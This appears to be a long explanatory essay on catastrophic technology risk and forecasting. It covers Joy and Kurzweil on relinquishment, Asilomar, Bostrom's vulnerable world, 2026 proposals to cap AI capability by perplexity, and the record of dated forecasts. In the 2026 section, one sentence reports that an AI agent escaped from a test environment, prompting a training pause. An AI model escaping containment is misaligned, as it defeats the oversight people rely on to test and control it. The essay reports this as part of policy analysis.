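The claim that somebody will misuse a widely available technology is much harder to escape, because it requires very few bad people. Suppose n people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

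1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on how many people have the ability:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of one within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% |

Real people are not equally dangerous, but the lesson is the same. A society can keep n small by restricting the technology, lower p by watching or deterring people, or build defences so that attacks fail, and each approach has advocates.

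### Weapons that need only knowledge

In 1998 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil and heard him say that people would merge with robots. Joy had considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and came to accept that the technology was possible. He also decided that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with those he expected in the twenty-first.

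Generally, only states could build the older weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. A small group, or even one person, could therefore cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, which is easy to copy.

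Joy was most worried about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but thirty doublings turn one self-copying machine into about a billion. He quotes a scenario by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler in which tough artificial bacteria spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. A laboratory accident could start this without anyone intending harm.

Drexler had proposed a defence made of tiny machines that would act as a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also claimed that any shield against these technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. That is plausible for a shield made of powerful machines that have to be everywhere, but Joy gives little reason to believe it of simpler defences such as air filters, which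 can't attack the people they protect.

Joy therefore called for *relinquishment*, a decision not to develop a technology, or part of it, because of its dangers. He accepted that this would limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Relinquishment would also require inspections on an unprecedented scale, because companies were developing these technologies for ordinary commercial uses. People would lose some privacy and companies some trade secrets. Joy wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

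Bill Joy's main precedent for giving up dangerous technologies was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. American officials had concluded that the weapons were expensive to invent but would be easy for others to copy, so the country would be safer if it did not invent them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

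The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors to check compliance, and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The American decision shows that a country can give up a weapon it thinks it is better off without, but not that its rivals will do the same.

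Joy also thought that the breakthrough needed for self-copying nanomachines was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. His fear of engineered diseases has held up better, because pathogens already copy themselves.

### Kurzweil's case for narrow relinquishment

Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he often defended Joy against critics who thought the dangers were impossible. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He and Joy disagreed about how much technology to give up.

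Kurzweil's first reason for rejecting broad bans is that people would lose the benefits of the banned technologies. Cancer patients, for example, would lose treatments because someone might misuse the same research. He adds that people two centuries ago might have thought it mad to live with today's nuclear arsenals, but that few people today would go back to the short, disease-ridden lives of that time.

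Broad bans are also hard to define. Kurzweil saw nanotechnology as the result of engineers making things smaller in almost every industry, so there was no single programme to stop. He quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who argued that no one can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich economy. Kaczynski wanted to get rid of all technology. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled but thought the benefits were worth the risks.

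Finally, he argued that a broad ban would drive research underground. Responsible scientists would obey it, leaving terrorists and other less responsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute under which engineers would not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. Another option was to ban machines that carry the code for their own replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so operators could stop the machines from spreading by cutting off the instructions. Natural organisms can't be stopped this way because each cell carries its own DNA.

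He combined this with regulation, police surveillance and faster defences. As evidence that defences could work, he cited computer viruses, which people had once feared would destroy the networks they lived on. He estimated that antivirus software and other protections had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers. He thought people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat than they had to this nuisance.

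Kurzweil doesn't show how he reached that estimate, and an average is a poor measure of protection against catastrophes. A defence could have an excellent record for fifty years and then fail once, killing a billion people. Software is also unusually easy to defend, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours and restore lost files from a backup. A new vaccine takes months, and the deaths in the meantime can't be reversed.

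His warning about underground research is strongest for technologies that need only knowledge and an ordinary laboratory, which are the ones Joy feared most. It is much weaker for anything that needs a huge factory or rare materials.

Training the most capable AI models takes data centres that cost billions of dollars and would be hard to hide, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, because it is a file. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, will increasingly approach today's most capable systems. Restrictions on AI are therefore much easier to enforce before a model has been trained and released than afterwards.

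### What happened after Asilomar

Biologists had already tried partial restraint. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

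In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They let most of the research resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments.

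The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experiments went ahead without the accidents people had feared. The restraint did little to delay useful applications, and by 1982 diabetics in the United States could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria, one of the benefits Kurzweil mentions in his reply to Joy.

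Asilomar mostly supports Kurzweil's view, since the lasting restrictions were narrow and most of the research continued. But the biologists first halted all the experiments that worried them, which is closer to what Joy wanted and gave them time to design the precautions.

Conditions were also unusually favourable for a pause. Few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and the scientists would have been the first victims of an accident. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet programme went on to use the same techniques. Because the hazards turned out to be smaller than feared, nobody can say whether the precautions prevented a disaster. The case shows that scientists can agree to pause when they share a worry and lose little by waiting, but AI companies have much more money at stake.

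### The vulnerable world

Joy feared particular technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if any future invention proved as dangerous as Joy thought nanotechnology would be.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. People have drawn mostly white and grey balls so far. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly through luck, since they rarely know what an invention will make possible until they have it. He also notes that they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

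Nuclear weapons might have been what Nick Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. When physicists discovered how to release the energy of the atom, a bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. People could not have known from the physics of the 1930s that this would be impossible.

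Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of abilities that makes devastation extremely likely, unless they change how the world is governed. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because police can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve their most serious common problems, and some of the world's billions of people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them.

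Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people can cause mass destruction cheaply | A nuclear bomb made at home |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Each of two rivals can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do a little harm, and it adds up to devastation | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
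| Surprising strangelets | People use a technology without knowing it is deadly | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The fear of an unexpected disaster has some basis. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy mentions a revised calculation that put the risk at three in a million. That calculation was right, but in 1954 American physicists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would hardly react, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

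Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could be thorough enough to protect the world by itself. That leaves two main remedies. Governments would need preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt to use easy nukes, and the world would need some form of global governance that can make states cooperate to prevent a first strike or a shared environmental disaster.

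To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings for signs of forbidden work and alerts human officers, who can intervene within minutes. He doesn't recommend building this now. He argues that surveillance and global governance would have an important benefit in a vulnerable world, and that people should weigh this benefit against the dangers.

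Mass surveillance is also a dual-use technology, so its dangers are large. A system able to stop every would-be mass murderer could also stop every dissident. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government would remove one of the main weaknesses of totalitarian regimes, which is that their leaders and subjects can see freer and richer countries outside. A tyranny that controlled the whole world might therefore last much longer than any in the past, and it could be as bad as the catastrophe that surveillance was supposed to prevent.

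If a black ball appears suddenly, governments may not have time to build a surveillance system afterwards, so they would have to build one in advance without knowing whether they needed it. They could leave it switched off until then, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would be risky too, since someone could switch it on for another purpose.

He also doesn't show that the urn contains a black ball. He argues that people have no good reason to be confident that it doesn't, which is enough to justify research and precautions, but probably not a camera on every person. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects two extremes: a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions, and one in which a single company or oligopoly controls the economy. Finding an arrangement that avoids both is harder than rejecting them, but defences that ordinary people control would at least help.

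### Choosing what to develop first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It requires influencing only the order in which inventions arrive, not stopping progress. For example, a vaccine that exists before an engineered virus can save far more people than one that arrives a year after the virus.

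*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Some defend against it from outside, as vaccines do. Others replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in contrast to the view that people should speed up all technology. He wants faster progress on protection against physical attacks, diseases, hacking and misinformation, preferably in forms that don't give more power to a central authority. He gives the example of Switzerland, where mountains made conquest difficult and helped people govern themselves. Cleaner indoor air might similarly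 protect people from many diseases without anyone being tracked.

If defences like these were good enough, the world would need less of the surveillance Bostrom describes. But it is often hard to tell in advance which technologies will favour defence. To develop a vaccine, scientists have to study the disease, and what they learn may help someone make it worse. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. OpenAI reports that its president, Greg Brockman, has spoken of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most capable AI can help defenders. Defences also have to reach people who can't pay for them, and companies have little incentive to make that happen.

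An intelligence explosion would make the order of inventions harder to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, including new weapons, while people and institutions would not speed up nearly as much. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

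AI could speed up the design of vaccines and secure software too, but not necessarily the clinical trials, elections and treaties that much protection depends on. Buterin came to accept that defences might need more time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Large AI chips would keep running only if several international bodies authorised them every week.

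### The proposals of 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also arguing for slower progress. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

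On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to set these limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

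Their reasoning goes beyond misuse. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the gap in ability is dangerous whoever owns the machine and whatever its goals are.

Any limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The test comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. Companies usually report its logarithm, which they call loss:

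perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A limit based on loss would have to be precise, because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability.

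Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because companies keep finding ways to get better models out of the same chips, so a cap on computing power alone would allow more capable models every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several.

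Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* points out that the later o3 also has roughly the same loss and scores 149 (Lorica, 2026).

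If companies agreed to cap only loss, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous way to improve AI. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the cap was lifted.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might well be smaller, because companies would move money and staff to improvements the cap didn't cover.

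Enforcement is a bigger gap. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check or compare the scores, whereas in 1974 any biologist could tell whether an experiment was on Berg's list.

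Kaplan's reply suggests putting outside evaluators inside the companies. Faisal reports that Dario Amodei went further, publishing proposals for legislation on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay and saying that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks. According to Sanders, Altman said in the podcast interview of 6 December that governments should set the limits.

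In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It is much closer to Joy's relinquishment than to Kurzweil's. The title of Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) raises an objection Kurzweil would recognise, that the ban covers too much. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

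A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than a ban on nanotechnology as long as training requires enormous data centres. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. A ban in one country would also not stop training in another. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

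## How dated forecasts have fared

How urgently AI needs limits depends partly on how soon it might surpass people. Forecasters have been predicting dates for such turning points for more than a century, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts' accuracy. Most of the older forecasts set dates that were too early. Over the last two years, forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it.

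### The population singularity of 2026

In November 1960, the journal Science published a forecast of a mathematical singularity. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The forecast was very accurate for about thirty years but eventually failed completely.

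Von Foerster and his students argued that crowding slows the growth of most species, because individuals compete for food, and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster. If N is the population, they assumed:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

The number of people added each year is the growth rate times N, so it is proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). Any power above one gives a hyperbola, and the solution is:

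N = K / τ^k

Here τ (tau) is the number of years left until the singularity. The three fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had a k of 0.99 and put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by that gives 2.79 billion people. The same calculation for later years can be set beside United Nations estimates of the real population:

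| Year | Formula | Real population | Error | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low | 34 years |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.3 billion | 5% too low | 19 years |
| 2000 | 6.89 billion | 6.2 billion | 11% too high | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | more than three times too high | 3.5 years |

N doubles when τ^0.99 halves, which happens when τ has shrunk to 2^(−1/0.99), or 0.497, of its starting value. Doubling therefore takes 0.503 of the time remaining, or about half. The 1960 article states the general rule correctly but misprints the coefficient as 0.445. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, which is consistent with the misprinted coefficient. The actual population took about 38 years to double from its 1960 level.

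The formula stayed close to the actual population until the 1990s partly because two errors offset each other. It implied that growth would rise from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent by 1990. Growth was faster than that at first, peaking at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, because better medicine, sanitation and food supplies had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. Growth then slowed, but by that time the population was ahead of the formula, and the lead took decades to disappear. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993.

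The growth rate was an earlier sign that the formula was failing. From about the mid-1970s the population was growing more slowly than the formula required, though its size still matched well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists an article he published in Science as late as 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was ahead of schedule, but its growth had stopped accelerating some twenty years before.

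The formula failed because people had fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says von Foerster did not allow for that choice. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his students had written that a stable population would require roughly this reduction, and had imagined a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. Nobody built one for the world, and although some governments used coercion, China's above all, birth rates in most countries fell because families wanted fewer children and could get contraception.

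Growth slowed, as sceptics would expect, but not because food or land ran out, so the outcome doesn't quite fit either side of the argument about growth curves. It is closer to Modis's argument that societies restrain runaway trends, sometimes without meaning to. The case also shows what to look for in an intelligence explosion, which has a similar loop with AI researchers in place of people. A company can copy an AI researcher without anyone raising a child, so the link that adds researchers looks stronger. But the loop still needs chips, electricity and people willing to keep it running.

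The exact day was a joke, though von Foerster presented it seriously in public. Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the forecast's error of 5.5 years either way was too large to specify a day. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then learned just before publication that the letter was also a joke. Luis Rocha, who discussed the equation with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and that his larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts.

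It would therefore be unfair to call von Foerster a failed prophet, but his equation is still a fair test of extrapolation. It had more support than most forecasts of a technological singularity, fitting almost two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his students also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Nothing happened on the predicted date, even though the estimates had been converging on it.

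They also stressed that they were extending their data by only 4 per cent. That is true if the extension is measured in years, but over those years the formula had the population growing from three billion to infinity. For the start of 2026 it gave more than 200 billion people. The actual number in October was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

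The margin of 5.5 years was misleading for a different reason. It measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the hyperbola was the right curve, but left out the chance that it wasn't. Li and colleagues' ranges for an intelligence explosion have the same limitation. They account for uncertainty about r and for random delays, but not for the chance that the growth equation stops working.

### From Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

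Henry Adams had much less data. Fisher and Severini trace his "Law of Acceleration" to 1904, when he used the growth of coal output to measure progress. World output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, it would have doubled twelve more times by 2020, reaching 4,096 times its 1900 level, but it grew to only about ten times that level.

The 2025 date came from a 1909 essay in which Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the one before. If a mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the next would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after that about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams also considered a mechanical phase of 400 years, ending in 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years, ending around 2025.

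Thought does not appear to have reached a limit in either year. The method could not have worked, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams took the square root of 300 years and got about 17 years, but if he had counted the same period as 30 decades, he would have got about 5.5 decades, or 55 years, and therefore a different date.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. They were nowhere near that in 1985, and in 2026 they still can't do all the work of a nurse or a plumber. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997.

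In the same year as Simon's forecast, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. It didn't, but this counts less against him than Simon's miss does against Simon. Someone who gives events a probability of just over half should be wrong almost half the time, so a single failure can't show whether Good's judgement was poor or he was unlucky.

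Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. AI now surpasses people at some of the hardest intellectual work, including mathematics, but Vinge meant a mind more intelligent than people generally. Companies still need people for a lot of work that takes judgement. If no such mind exists by the end of 2030, his argument from hardware trends will look weaker.

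These four forecasts are famous, so they are not a fair sample of what people expected. People remember Simon's partly because it was so wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh looked more systematically in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and found that experts had a poor record of forecasting human-level AI. Their dates did not converge, and they had no visible advantage over other people. One likely reason is the lack of feedback. Simon had to wait twenty years to find out that he was wrong, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day.

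### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil is unusual in having published a long list of predictions with dates. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil and several groups of volunteers have since graded the first two sets:

| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | Partly right or undecided |
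|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

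Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised the volunteers. He had graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one he couldn't classify. For a larger test, he split the text into 172 statements and asked people to rate each from true to false on a five-point scale. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), his notes on the method, reports that nine people returned 531 ratings, about three per statement, and that one of them rated all 172. The volunteers worked through the statements in random order, so nobody could choose the easy ones or the obvious failures.

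Armstrong allowed two extra years, until 2011, and did not mark predictions down for being trivial. But he told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when the wording was vague. A prediction counted only if someone reading it in 1999 could have understood and used it. The second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, had nearly the same rules but could choose which statements to rate. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), which summarizes the results, calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

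Much of the gap comes from words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he marks this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. He also defends a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by arguing that he had not said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), replied that they were still a niche product. A market survey forecast that they would make up only about 6 per cent of non-memory semiconductors even by 2015.

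More broadly, Rennie complains that a loose reading can make a prediction true but useless. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothes and the surroundings. If smartphones fulfil this prediction, it was already coming true as he spoke, since some people in the audience probably had one.

Kurzweil also counted several predictions as essentially correct when the technologies were still a few years away, because he had made his predictions by the decade. For example, telephones that translate speech were not on sale in June 2009, but speech translation apps were popular by the end of that year. Leniency seems fair in this case, and Armstrong's two-year grace period would have covered it too.

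How graders divide a text into predictions can change the score even when they agree on the facts. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. Only the second half was right. Armstrong counted two predictions, so Kurzweil got one right, but he would have got none if the sentence had counted as one prediction. By one estimate, requiring every part of a prediction to be right would lower Kurzweil's score to between 10 and 20 per cent. Kurzweil's own count of his predictions rose from 108 to 147 in nine months, and his success rate fell by eight percentage points.

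Kurzweil reasonably objects that his critics often pick out the failures. One critic listed five predictions as false and only three as accurate. Armstrong's random order avoids this, but a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers may have misjudged some predictions because they didn't know about products that had only recently gone on sale. Kurzweil may equally have overestimated how widespread new products were.

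In Armstrong's second round, which covered Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings, about half of them "false", the lowest grade. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, they again had to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. They also had to ignore the 2020 pandemic, which moved most meetings and classes online a year later than Kurzweil had predicted.

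All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five of the predictions for 2019 were simply false, including that telephone calls would routinely include realistic three-dimensional images and that people could enter virtual environments they could touch. The most accurate prediction was that society would still have an underclass. The second most accurate, which was far from obvious in 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but still worry about their privacy.

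These scores are hard to judge. The statements didn't each have an even chance of coming true, so 50 per cent isn't the score to expect from guessing. They also depend on one another, since faster chips can make several come true together. Other futurists may do worse. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several of them, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 per cent and thought Buckminster Fuller's checkable predictions had fared very badly. But Luu used his own rules, so his figures aren't directly comparable with Armstrong's.

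Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. He expected computers to use carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they still use silicon. Speech recognition and machine translation did become good enough for ordinary conversation, though only shortly before the deadline. On this evidence, his forecast of human-level AI in 2029 deserves more trust than his forecast that people will merge with machines by 2045, because merging would require devices that work inside the brain.

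Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is usually right about what will happen but wrong about when. If everything took twice as long as he expected in 1999, his predictions for 2019 would come true in 2039, and human-level AI would arrive in 2059 instead of 2029. That timeline would fit virtual reality fairly well, but it now looks much too slow for AI.

### AI progress that beat the forecasts

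*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI specialists also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
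|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
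| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, was more optimistic than most forecasters about both test scores, but AI still easily exceeded his forecasts. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in 2030. The largest error, in the last row, comes from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. It asked when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a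 problem by the end of 2027.

Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly fast, underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a low score grows by multiplying, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20, so the score can look stuck for a long time and then climb quickly.

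Eighteen months is a short test, and the results are not fully independent because nearly all the measures depend on the same faster trend. Anyone who doubted that trend was likely to be wrong about most of them at once, while a forecaster who always expects rapid progress will score well whenever progress is rapid. Some of Todd's early forecasts were also informal, and he had to decide how to score them himself. Of his five formal forecasts, three gave ranges that included the actual result and two were much too low.

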